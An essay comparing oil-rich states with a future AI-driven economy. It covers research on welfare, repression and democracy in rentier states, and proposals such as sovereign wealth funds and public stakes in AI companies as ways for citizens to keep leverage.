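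Infant mortality counts deaths before the age of one, while child mortality normally counts deaths before the age of five and so can't be lower. On a common measure, the gap in 2010 would be at least as wide. A bigger problem with the comparison is that Oman had about 25 more years to spend its oil money. It began exporting oil in the late 1960s, while Equatorial Guinea became a large producer only in the mid-1990s. Even so, Equatorial Guinea had been rich in oil for over a decade by 2010, and more than a tenth of its babies were still dying.

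Oil did not at first lead Oman's government to spend generously on welfare. Sultan Said, who ruled when prospectors found it, stalled most of the few health and education projects he had started. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." In 1965 a left-wing rebellion began in the southern region of Dhofar, and by 1968 the rebels wanted to overthrow the monarchy throughout the country. In that year's budget, 75% of spending went to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education.

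In 1970 a second movement attacked the armed forces in the rest of Oman. That July, Said's son Qaboos deposed his father with British support and within days ordered new schools and clinics. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Government spending more than doubled by 1971 but was still only 92% of revenue, because oil income was growing so fast.

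Qaboos used both welfare and force. In 1975 his government spent more than 500 million rials, over ten times as much as in 1971, and 45% of it went on defence and security. By 1976 the army had defeated the rebels in Dhofar, some of whom had already changed sides in response to the new services and the sultan's generous treatment of defectors.

Growing revenue meant Qaboos could afford all this, but it does not explain why he wanted to, since his father's revenue had been growing too. The records show that both Qaboos and the British thought development was needed to prevent a revolution. Eibl and Hertog acknowledge that British advisers had unusual influence in Oman. A different heir might also have responded to the same rebellion with force alone.

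The sultan kept the services after 1976, when he no longer faced a serious rebellion, and Oman still provides them. A ruler like the elite in Acemoglu and Robinson's model could have withdrawn them once the threat had passed. Eibl and Hertog suggest that welfare programmes tend to last because cutting them would give people a shared grievance to organise around. Drago and Laine discuss this research in *The Intelligence Curse*, but they expect such concessions to be unstable because a regime can always return to repression. Oman is a counterexample, though its rulers have always had to rely on human soldiers to suppress any unrest that cuts might cause.

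### Whether threats make oil states generous

Eibl and Hertog then tested their explanation on countries around the world. They looked for mass movements that posed a substantial threat to a regime and wanted to take over the central government. They compared each threatened country with a weighted combination of unthreatened countries whose schooling or health care had been developing in the same way before the threat arose.

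In oil-rich countries that faced the threat, secondary school enrolment was on average about 15 percentage points higher than expected over the 15 years after it appeared. Access to health care and education also became more equal. Threatened countries without much oil had no such improvement, probably because their governments could not afford both military and social spending.

The result for secondary schools comes from only nine oil-rich countries. It also seems to depend on what the rebels wanted, since the improvements followed left-wing movements but not religious or fascist ones. Separatist movements did not raise enrolment, but they were followed by a larger gain in equal access to education than movements seeking to take over the government. That larger gain fits the theory poorly, though the estimate comes from only five oil-rich countries and could be due to chance.

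Threats are not random either, since people may rebel because services are bad, and bad services have more room to improve. The comparison with countries on a similar path reduces this problem but can't remove it. Eibl and Hertog also did not test whether oil-rich rulers who face no threat provide less than rulers without oil. Most earlier studies found that resource wealth went with worse health and schooling, but many of them compared oil states with other countries of equal GDP. Oil raises GDP directly, so these studies compared oil states that would otherwise be poor with countries that have been industrial for generations. The few studies that avoid this problem found that resources improved health and education.

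Oman's large income made welfare affordable, but according to this research, the government provided it only after people had become dangerous to the regime. That motive is worrying for an economy that runs on AI.

### Whether spending and repression prevent democracy

Welfare could improve people's lives and still help to deny them the vote. In his 2001 article, Ross tested whether government spending explains why oil-reliant countries are less democratic. When government consumption was higher by 10 percentage points of GDP, the democracy score was about 0.3 points lower on his 10-point scale. Accounting for this spending reduced the estimated effect of oil by 7%, while accounting for taxes reduced it by 17%. The effect of spending was about as strong after three years as after one, unlike the effect of taxes.

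Government consumption is a crude measure of patronage, the jobs and favours that rulers hand out in return for support. It includes soldiers' salaries as well as teachers', and leaves out cash payments to citizens. The 7% figure could therefore partly reflect repression, or be too low an estimate of the effect of buying support.

Ross tested repression separately, using military budgets from 1985 to 1995. Countries that exported more oil spent more on their armed forces, and ethnic tension did not explain why. But the link between military spending and less democracy was only marginally significant, and accounting for military spending reduced the effect of oil by just 6%. Mineral exporters spent less on their armed forces than other countries, although in his main results minerals harmed democracy about as much as oil did. Military budgets are also an indirect measure of repression, since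 they include defence against neighbours and exclude much of the spending on police.

In *A political economy of human rights*, DeMeritt and Young (2013) argue that a government funded by taxes loses money when it attacks its own people, because those it imprisons or kills stop paying tax and everyone else becomes less willing to pay. Oil revenue removes much of that cost. They measure repression directly in 141 countries from 1977 to 1999, on a scale from 0 to 8 that combines killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment.

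Countries that earned more than a third of their export revenue from fuel violated these rights more, after accounting for democracy, income, war and violent opposition. These countries were about 6 percentage points more likely to score 4, in the middle of the scale, but only 0.1 percentage points more likely to score 8, the worst. DeMeritt and Young suggest that rulers avoid the most extreme violence because it provokes later revolts, which oil money does not prevent.

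Their result for oil exporters held when they accounted for the unusual level of repression in the Middle East and North Africa. When they measured oil and gas rents per head instead, the effect remained statistically significant on only one of three measures of repression. Like much research on oil and democracy, the study mainly compares countries with one another.

Repression may not explain why oil-rich governments stay in power, even if oil makes them more violent. Benjamin Smith found in 2004 that oil-rich regimes lasted longer even after he accounted for repression. Falling oil prices in the 1980s brought more protests but did not make the regimes most dependent on oil noticeably more likely to fall. If those regimes had survived only by buying support or paying for police, more of them should have fallen when the money ran short. Smith thought they survived because of the political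 coalitions their rulers had built, which a government newly enriched by AI might not have.

### Security forces without people

Even rulers with oil money have always needed people to enforce their orders. The Shah of Iran spent much of his country's oil income on the armed forces, but in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and his government collapsed.

Soldiers and police can limit a government by refusing orders. Kulveit and colleagues describe a second limit, which is that soldiers and police can overthrow a government that treats them or their families too badly, or stand aside while someone else overthrows it. AI could weaken both limits by doing much of the work of soldiers and police. AI could also help a government predict unrest and stop it before it spreads.

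In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, automation would make repression cheaper. Much of the expense today comes from paying soldiers well and choosing them for loyalty, the only ways a ruler can reduce the risk that they will change sides. The elite in the earlier example gave people the vote because a reliable force cost $40 billion a year. If automation cut that to $10 billion, the elite would keep power for itself. Better surveillance would also make a revolt less likely to succeed, which would weaken the threat the poor pose to the elite.

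Ross found that oil exporters spent more on the military but did not employ a larger share of their workers in it. The extra money presumably went on equipment or higher pay. A rich government can therefore already buy some military strength without more soldiers, but it still needs people to operate the equipment.

Human soldiers do not reliably protect citizens from repression, since armies have often fired on unarmed crowds. Automation may still leave some people who could refuse orders. At least at first, engineers would have to maintain the systems and officers would have to command them, but a ruler could watch and reward a few hundred specialists more easily than an army of 200,000. Developers could also design military AI to refuse unlawful orders, but this would protect citizens only if the ruler could not change the design.

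Automated forces would also protect rulers from their own generals. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems that a government can control do not build up independent power or challenge the government out of personal conviction. Dictators who fear a military coup may therefore want to automate their armies even if they expect no trouble from the public. Democracies may automate theirs to keep up with foreign rivals.

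### The falling cost of generosity

Great wealth would also make welfare easier to afford. Suppose an elite controls a country of 10 million people, and a decent living costs $10,000 per person per year, or $100 billion in total. If the elite's income is $200 billion a year, supporting everyone takes half of it. If AI raises that income to $2 trillion and the cost of living stays the same, supporting everyone takes 5%.

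A richer elite also has more to lose in a revolt. Suppose it values staying in power at ten years' income. The table shows how much the payments would have to reduce the annual chance of losing power for an elite that cared only about itself to value them at $100 billion.

| Elite's income | Value of staying in power | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $2 trillion | 5 percentage points |
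| $2 trillion | $20 trillion | 0.5 percentage points |

Greater wealth alone makes an elite far more likely to gain financially from generosity. But if automated policing had already cut the annual risk to 0.1%, payments that eliminated the remaining risk would be worth only $20 billion a year to the elite, a fifth of their cost. A selfish elite would then pay much less or nothing, however rich it was.

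Few people are completely selfish. An elite that cared even slightly about everyone else might give up 5% of its income even if it would refuse to give up half. Drago and Laine object that a country that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind its rivals. The competitive pressure against such a tax would be much weaker at 5% than at 50%, though an elite fighting for its survival might still resent the expense. The more serious problem is that citizens would depend on the elite's goodwill, which a new ruler might not share.

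Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, find that paying oil wealth directly to people prevents conflict better than paying it to local governments. They also argue that giving away a large share of the wealth can prevent conflict, while giving away a small share can trigger it. A rich elite that tried to keep people quiet with a very small income might therefore provoke conflict, if people were still able to fight.

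Drago and Laine expect AI to let governments detect nearly every major threat, and autonomous drones to defeat armed uprisings. They conclude that autocracies which can replace human labour will neglect their people, and that democracy is probably necessary to avoid this. Their prediction is reasonable if a ruler wants only money and power and fully controls the machines. It is less convincing if several factions share control, because one of them might seek public support against the others.

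### Coups and propaganda

A small group that controlled AI systems could seize power while most adults still had jobs, if machines could do enough of the work that now requires soldiers and officials to cooperate. A government or company could also use AI to influence what voters believe, and voters persuaded that all was well would have no reason to strike. Both could happen long before labour's share of income approached zero, so some people see them as more urgent dangers than the loss of workers' economic leverage.

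Drago and Laine's argument implies that propaganda and coups become easier when people lose economic leverage. They point out that people without money struggle to make demands. Such people would also struggle to pay for the newspapers, parties and lawsuits that can expose propaganda. Workers the country needs can make it ungovernable after a coup. When right-wing troops seized Berlin in March 1920, German unions called a general strike and the coup collapsed within days. If AI had been running the railways, power stations and ministries, the plotters could have ignored the strike.

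This is a good reason to treat the dangers as connected, but it doesn't show which would come first. If a government automated its army while most other workers were hard to replace, a general strike might still defeat a coup. Economic leverage is less useful against propaganda, because people won't use it unless they know something is wrong.

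## Whether established democracies and public ownership would protect citizens

The best objection to the argument about leverage is probably that people who lost their jobs to AI in a democracy would still have the vote. If most voters lived on public money, they would have strong reason to elect politicians who taxed the owners of AI. The Shah of Iran and the sultans of Oman never had to win an election, but the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, has held competitive elections for more than two centuries.

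Retired people are already in roughly this position. They can't strike, and they pay less tax than workers, yet rich democracies give them pensions that politicians hardly dare to cut. Social Security, the American public pension, costs about 5% of GDP. When President George W. Bush tried to privatise part of it in 2005, soon after winning re-election, his plan never reached a vote in Congress. But retired people have allies whom unemployed people might lack, because workers expect to retire themselves and many feel that pensioners earned their pensions.

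The objection also does nothing for people in China, which has leading AI companies but no competitive national elections.

### Norway, Botswana and Alaska

Norway, Botswana and Alaska were all holding elections when prospectors made their largest finds, and all three still hold them.

| | Institutions before the discovery | How the government manages the income | What citizens receive |
|---|---|---|---|
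| Norway | A stable democracy since 1905; found oil in 1969 | Taxes oil profits at 78%, saves the money in a fund that invests only abroad, and aims to spend about 3% of the fund a year | Public services, but no personal payment |
| Botswana | First national election in 1965; found diamonds in 1967 | Owns half of the main mining company and saves some of the income in a fund | Cheap or free schools and clinics, and many public jobs |
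| Alaska | A US state since 1959; found its largest oil field in 1968 | Puts at least a quarter of its oil royalties into a fund and can spend only the fund's earnings | A yearly dividend ($1,000 in 2025) and no state income tax |

Norway's oil fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. They credit the country's institutions, citing Steinar Holden, an economist who advised its finance ministry. According to Holden, Norway already had little corruption, reliable courts and journalists who watched the government closely when it found oil. Drago and Laine conclude that few countries could copy Norway. That matters less for AI than for oil, since several of the countries likely to earn most from AI already have similar institutions. But Drago and Laine also note that freedom declined around the world in 2024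 for the nineteenth year in a row.

Botswana was one of the poorest countries in the world and had been independent for only a year when it found diamonds. So a long democratic history can't be essential, although Tswana chiefs had a much older custom of consulting the public at open assemblies. One party won every election for 58 years, then lost badly in 2024, during a slump in diamond sales. The president conceded at once. Voters could remove a government that controlled the diamond money, but did so only when there was less of it. The oil producers that became more democratic as their production declined followed a similar pattern.

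### Discoveries in weaker and stronger democracies

In *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti (2019) tested whether democratic institutions protect a country from the political effects of oil. They studied 12 developing countries after their oil discoveries peaked, when prospectors began to find less new oil. They compared each country with a mix of countries that had not reached such a peak, weighted to match its earlier democracy scores. For India, the mix was mostly Japan and Costa Rica.

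On average, the 12 countries ended up 8% less democratic than their comparison mixes. Twenty-five years after its peak, Cameroon scored −4 on a scale from −10 to 10, while its mix scored about 5. Brazil fell far behind its mix for a decade and then caught up. Of the 12, only India and Colombia had strong democracies beforehand, and neither had a statistically significant decline.

Two countries is a very small sample, and neither depended much on oil. Natural resource rents averaged 2.3% of GDP in India and 6.6% in Colombia in the years before their peaks. Colombia also ended up more than two points below the mix of other countries it was compared with, a gap that Masi and Ricciuti's test could not distinguish from chance. Malaysia had been almost as democratic, but Masi and Ricciuti dropped it because no mix of other countries matched its history. They had no data on rich democracies such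 as Norway or Britain. Their result agrees with the earlier research that found little effect of oil on democracies, but hardly any of the democracies in either relied on a resource as heavily as Kuwait does.

Guyana may help fill that gap. It began producing oil in 2019 and quickly became one of the world's largest producers per person. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, chose it as a country where a political resource curse should be especially likely. They found that oil had not caused Guyana's recent democratic decline. They blame deep ethnic divisions, parties with little commitment to democracy, and elections in which the winner takes all the power. But oil has had only a few years to do any damage, and the prize for winning such an election is now much larger.

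### American states that depend on resources

Federal law prevents an American state from becoming a dictatorship, so any harm from oil would have to be milder than that. *Lessons from Strange Cases* (2008), by Goldberg, Wibbels and Mvukiyehe, used case studies of Texas and Louisiana and 73 years of data on the states. It found that states that depended more on natural resources grew more slowly and had less competitive politics.

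Huey Long, who became Louisiana's governor in 1928, taxed oil to pay for free schoolbooks, borrowed heavily to build roads, and used public jobs to create a political machine that few opponents could beat. People got services they badly needed but lost much of their ability to choose a different government. Oil can't be the only cause, because Texas and Louisiana had stopped most Black citizens from voting and were one-party states for decades.

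Voters may also find it harder to judge a government when a resource dominates the economy. In states dominated by natural resources or farming, economic performance had little to do with whether incumbents won elections for governor between 1950 and 1998. The link was much stronger in other states. Voters probably knew that governors couldn't control oil and crop prices. If AI companies produced most of a country's growth, voters could likewise lose one of the simplest ways to tell a good government from a bad one.

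The damage may depend on how corrupt a state's politics already are. *Deep Determinants of Corruption?* uses federal corruption convictions in all 50 states from 1976 to 2012 to argue that resource windfalls increase corruption where it is already high but not in less corrupt states. Convictions are an imperfect measure, since they also depend on how hard prosecutors look. In Alaska, where prosecutors looked hard, executives of the oil services company VECO pleaded guilty in 2007 to bribing state legislators who had been voting on oil taxes.

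These results suggest that an established democracy could keep its elections while AI wealth made them less competitive, so citizens would gain less from voting.

### Dunning's case for rents

Oil could make the rich less afraid of elections, as Dunning argues happened in Latin America. Suppose voters want $40 billion a year of schools and hospitals, paid for by taxing landowners. A coup would end these taxes but cost the landowners $20 billion a year in lost trade, so they would prefer a coup to paying the tax. If the government received $30 billion a year from oil, it would need only $10 billion from the landowners, and they would tolerate elections.

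In *Crude Democracy* (2008), Dunning applies this to Venezuela, which stayed democratic for decades after 1958 while most of South America had coups, and ran into trouble when its oil revenue fell. He also studies Botswana, where diamonds reduced the need to tax wealthy cattle owners. He accepts that oil also makes control of the government more valuable, so the landowners in the example might prefer a coup after all if it let them keep the oil money.

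The argument mostly fails if the landowners own the AI. They would then earn $130 billion, but they would have to pay the whole $40 billion themselves, so they would still prefer the coup. The argument could work if a small group owned the AI and the rest of the rich were happy to tax that group instead of themselves. But rich people tend to own shares in many companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), large technology companies with AI businesses already make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of big American companies. A heavy tax on AI would therefore cost most rich Americans money.

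A publicly owned AI industry would fit Dunning's argument better, because the government could pay for services without taxing anyone. But the government would first have to take the industry from its owners, which is the kind of redistribution they fear.

Fast growth might still help, for the same reason it makes welfare easier for a rich elite to afford. If AI made the landowners much richer, $40 billion would be a small part of their income, and they might not think a coup worth the trouble and risk.

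### Democracies that need few workers

Drago and Laine could reply that Norway doesn't test their argument, because its government still needs people's work and taxes. The oil industry and its suppliers provide fewer than a tenth of Norwegian jobs. Other workers produce most of what the country consumes, and most of them pay income tax and a 25% sales tax on many goods. A Norwegian government that neglected its schools or provoked a general strike would soon be in serious trouble, however large its fund.

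This reply is correct, but some democracies have relied far less on their citizens' work and taxes. Nauru, a Pacific island with roughly 10,000 people, became independent in 1968, and phosphate made it one of the richest countries in the world per person. Foreign workers did most of the mining, many Nauruans had government jobs, and nobody paid income tax. According to rentier state theory, its rulers should have had little reason to listen to their citizens. Yet Nauru kept holding elections and changing its government, during the boom and after the phosphate ran low. Voting did not stop incompetent leaders from wasting most of the country's savings on bad investments.

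Nauru is tiny, and a politician there knows many of the voters personally. Botswana is a larger and less extreme case. More than a quarter of its labour force was unemployed in 2024, and diamond mining employs few people, but the government still left office when it lost the election. Both cases suggest that elections can survive when the main industry doesn't need most citizens' labour.

Neither country's government could have used machines to replace the police officers and officials who let an election result stand. A vote removes a government only if enough people with power obey the result. In old democracies, people have a strong habit of obeying election results. That habit would probably last for some time after automation, but nobody has seen how well it holds up when the army and civil service are largely AI.

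### Competition between states

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine discuss *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), a paper by MacInnes and colleagues, and draw on it for their concern that a generous country could fall behind its rivals. MacInnes and colleagues argue that countries can't freely choose how to organise themselves because they have to remain competitive. A new technology can make a harsher kind of society more competitive than the existing one, and other countries may then have to copy that society or be at its mercy.

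Drago and Laine use ancient metalwork as an example. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could fight with it, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm much of the population. Mass infantry replaced the chariots, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Drago and Laine fear that AI could concentrate them again, because a government that paid its citizens an income would have less to spend on AI and weapons.

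To see how quickly a generous country could fall behind, suppose two countries start with equal economies and would each grow by 10% a year if they reinvested all their spare income. One does so, while the other gives some of that income to its citizens and its growth falls in proportion.

| Spare income given to citizens | Growth of the generous country | Rival's relative size after 10 years | Rival's relative size after 50 years |
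|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 1.05 times | 1.26 times |
| 20% | 8% | 1.20 times | 2.5 times |
| 40% | 6% | 1.45 times | 6.4 times |

A country that gave away 5% would hardly notice the difference for decades. Rivals also find it hard to turn an economic lead into control of another country. Conquest has been rare since 1945, small countries have allies, and generous welfare states such as Denmark have survived beside much larger neighbours. The change from bronze to iron weapons took centuries, which gave harsh or gentle societies time to win or lose wars, whereas modern elections happen every few years.

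But fast growth would shorten this period. If the rival doubled its output every year and the generous country grew by 95%, the rival would build the same 26% lead in about nine years instead of 50. Politicians could also cut payments without first losing a war, because they feared that China or the United States was pulling ahead, even if the fear was wrong. Drago and Laine expect such pressure to continue however rich everyone becomes, because neither greed nor competition has a natural stopping point. They note that international tensions have grown in recent years despite record levels of wealth.

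Voters can also secure permanent protection before any of this happens, while governments still need them. Alaskans did something like this in 1976, when they amended their constitution to create the fund a year before oil began to flow through the pipeline. The state still can't spend the fund's principal. The constitution doesn't protect the dividend, which the state created later by ordinary law.

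### Income without control

The Alaska dividend shows the risk of relying on payments that people can't enforce. The state first paid it in 1982, two years after abolishing its income tax, and for decades politicians were afraid to cut it. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected a proposal to spend some of the fund's earnings on government.

Then oil prices collapsed in 2014, leaving a large budget deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of the money for the dividend, and each Alaskan received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature could decide how much to pay, regardless of the formula in the law. Walker abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018. His successor, Mike Dunleavy, had promised a full dividend of about $3,000, which would have required deep cuts to services. When Dunleavy vetoed more than $400 million of spending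 in 2019, including money for the state university, opponents started a campaign to remove him. The dividend that year was $1,606. By 2025 it was $1,000, less than a third of what the old formula would have paid.

Elected politicians made these cuts to fill a real budget gap, but an income tax would have been much easier on the poor. Losing $1,000 takes 5% of a $20,000 annual income and 0.5% of a $200,000 one. In 2020, Alaskans voted on whether to raise taxes on the largest oil fields. Oil companies spent heavily against the measure, and about 58% of voters rejected it. People who depended on the dividend could defend it only with their votes, and other voters and companies had different priorities.

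Other wealth funds give individuals even less control. Norwegians influence theirs only by electing a parliament, which sets the rules for the central bank's investments. Texas and New Mexico have used their funds mainly for education (Fortune, 2026). This may be a better use of the money than cash payments, but parents can't withhold any of the fund's money if the schools get worse.

### Shares that people can vote

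Shares can give their owners a vote as well as an income. In 1971 Congress settled the land claims of Alaska's Native peoples with 44 million acres of land and almost $1 billion. About 80,000 people received shares in more than 200 new corporations, whose boards they elect. They generally can't sell the shares unless shareholders vote to allow it. Congress had ignored the claims for a century, but it acted quickly once oil companies wanted to build a pipeline across land that Native groups claimed. The groups used a few years of strong leverage to gain ownership and voting rights that lasted after the pipeline was built.

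The ban on sales was important. In 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed money immediately and sold their vouchers cheaply, which let a few buyers collect large stakes. AI shares given to people who had lost their jobs could end up with the rich in the same way if the owners could sell them.

Workers can also gain some control over a company without owning shares. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, staff elect half of the supervisory board, although the shareholders' side can break a tie. A company that automated all of its jobs would have no staff to elect anyone. Shares avoid this problem because people keep them after they leave the company. In 1976 economists at Sweden's main union federation proposed that profitable companies issue new shares each year, worth 20% of their profits, to funds run by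 unions. The funds would eventually have controlled many of the companies. Employers fought the plan, the government introduced a much weaker version in 1984, and a later government abolished it in the early 1990s. Even Sweden's unions, which were among the strongest in the world, could not secure the original plan, so a similar transfer would be hard to win in the United States.

Even with voting shares, a person who owned one 250-millionth of an AI company would alone have almost no influence. Shareholders would have to organise, as voters and workers do, and many might vote for whatever raised the dividend.

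### Keys to the computing supply

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in 2024 that people might receive a share of the computing power that runs an advanced model, which they could use, sell or give away. A stricter version would give each person a cryptographic key to some of the chips that supply computing power, and those chips would run only while that person gave permission.

This would come closer than any payment to replacing the power to strike. If a tenth of the population withheld permission, a tenth of the computing would stop. An employer can weaken a strike by automating the work, but better AI would make each person's permission more valuable. People who disliked a new surveillance system could refuse to let it run on their share of the computing, even if they had no skills the government needed.

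The key system would also be very hard to set up. Manufacturers would have to build locks into the chips that neither the owners nor the government could remove, and companies could install unlocked chips in another country. If people could sell or lend their keys, companies would offer to manage them for a monthly fee, and most people would probably accept. Hospitals and power stations would need exemptions, which a government could stretch to cover its police. The keys would therefore work only if courts and inspectors were strong enough to enforce the rules.

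### Proposals for public stakes in AI

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would take half the stock of large AI companies through a one-time tax. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business. The fund could not sell the shares or use its money to bail out AI companies.

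Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in its press release that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could start by paying everyone in the country a little over $1,000 a year. These payments would total $350 billion, or 5% of the fund. Roll Call reports that Sanders expects the money to come from company dividends and acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit. Since the other shareholders would receive the same dividend per share, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total. This is almost three times what Korinek and McKelvey estimate the whole American AI sector added to GDP in 2025. The companies can't afford this now, though the sector is growing fast enough that they may be able to later.

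The bill would give the public some control as well as money. A seven-member commission would vote the shares, and Sanders wants it to block decisions that could cause widespread job losses. Half of the votes could stop anything that needs a majority. But the president would nominate the commissioners from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Citizens would have no vote of their own, and a president who took control of the commission would gain influence over every major AI company. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* warns that this influence would extend well beyond the AI industry.

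Roll Call thought the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, and the Congressional Research Service says that companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional. But *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a survey in which more than two-thirds of respondents supported making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund.

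AI companies have proposed much less. OpenAI suggested a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026, according to the American Action Forum, and by July it was discussing giving the US government 5% of its shares. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes the talks as very preliminary and says a deal would probably need an act of Congress. OpenAI wanted other AI companies to give up similar stakes, but Tom's Hardware reported that none had indicated it would. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5% instead of 50%, a payout calculated the same way would be about $100 per person a year.

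President Trump has also talked about voluntary stakes. His officials considered putting AI shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children, or into a sovereign wealth fund, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. In February 2025, Trump had ordered officials to plan such a fund. The Congressional Research Service notes that the White House had released no details of any AI stake by July 2026.

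The closest model for a public stake in OpenAI may be the government's 9.9% stake in the chip maker Intel, taken in August 2025. Axios reports that Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400% by July 2026. But the government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A similar deal with OpenAI would give the public money but little say in what the company did.

Anthropic has called for "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI, according to Axios. Individuals would own the accounts, so a legislature would find them harder to cut than a yearly dividend. Whether the accounts gave people any control over companies would depend on who voted the shares, and in most American retirement funds the fund manager votes them.

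Britain launched a £500 million fund in 2026 to invest in domestic AI start-ups. The Congressional Research Service describes the fund's purpose as reducing dependence on foreign AI. Less dependence could help Britain bargain with American companies, but the fund would not give British citizens a personal stake. The Chinese government's investments in AI companies often give it a say in the companies' decisions. Chinese citizens can't vote out the officials who use that power, so public ownership in China adds to the state's control over its people.

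Public stakes could also make governments more protective of AI companies. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may want the government as a shareholder partly as insurance against regulation. But Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of public stakes overlook their civic benefits. Those benefits are more likely if the public's shares carry voting rights and the officials who vote them must answer to the electorate.

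Norway avoids much of this conflict of interest by investing its fund abroad, so the government has little reason to favour the companies it owns. The United States could similarly collect a token tax or a profits tax from AI companies and invest the money in other industries. People would then have an income that did not depend on the success of a few AI companies, but the fund would have no vote on what those companies built.
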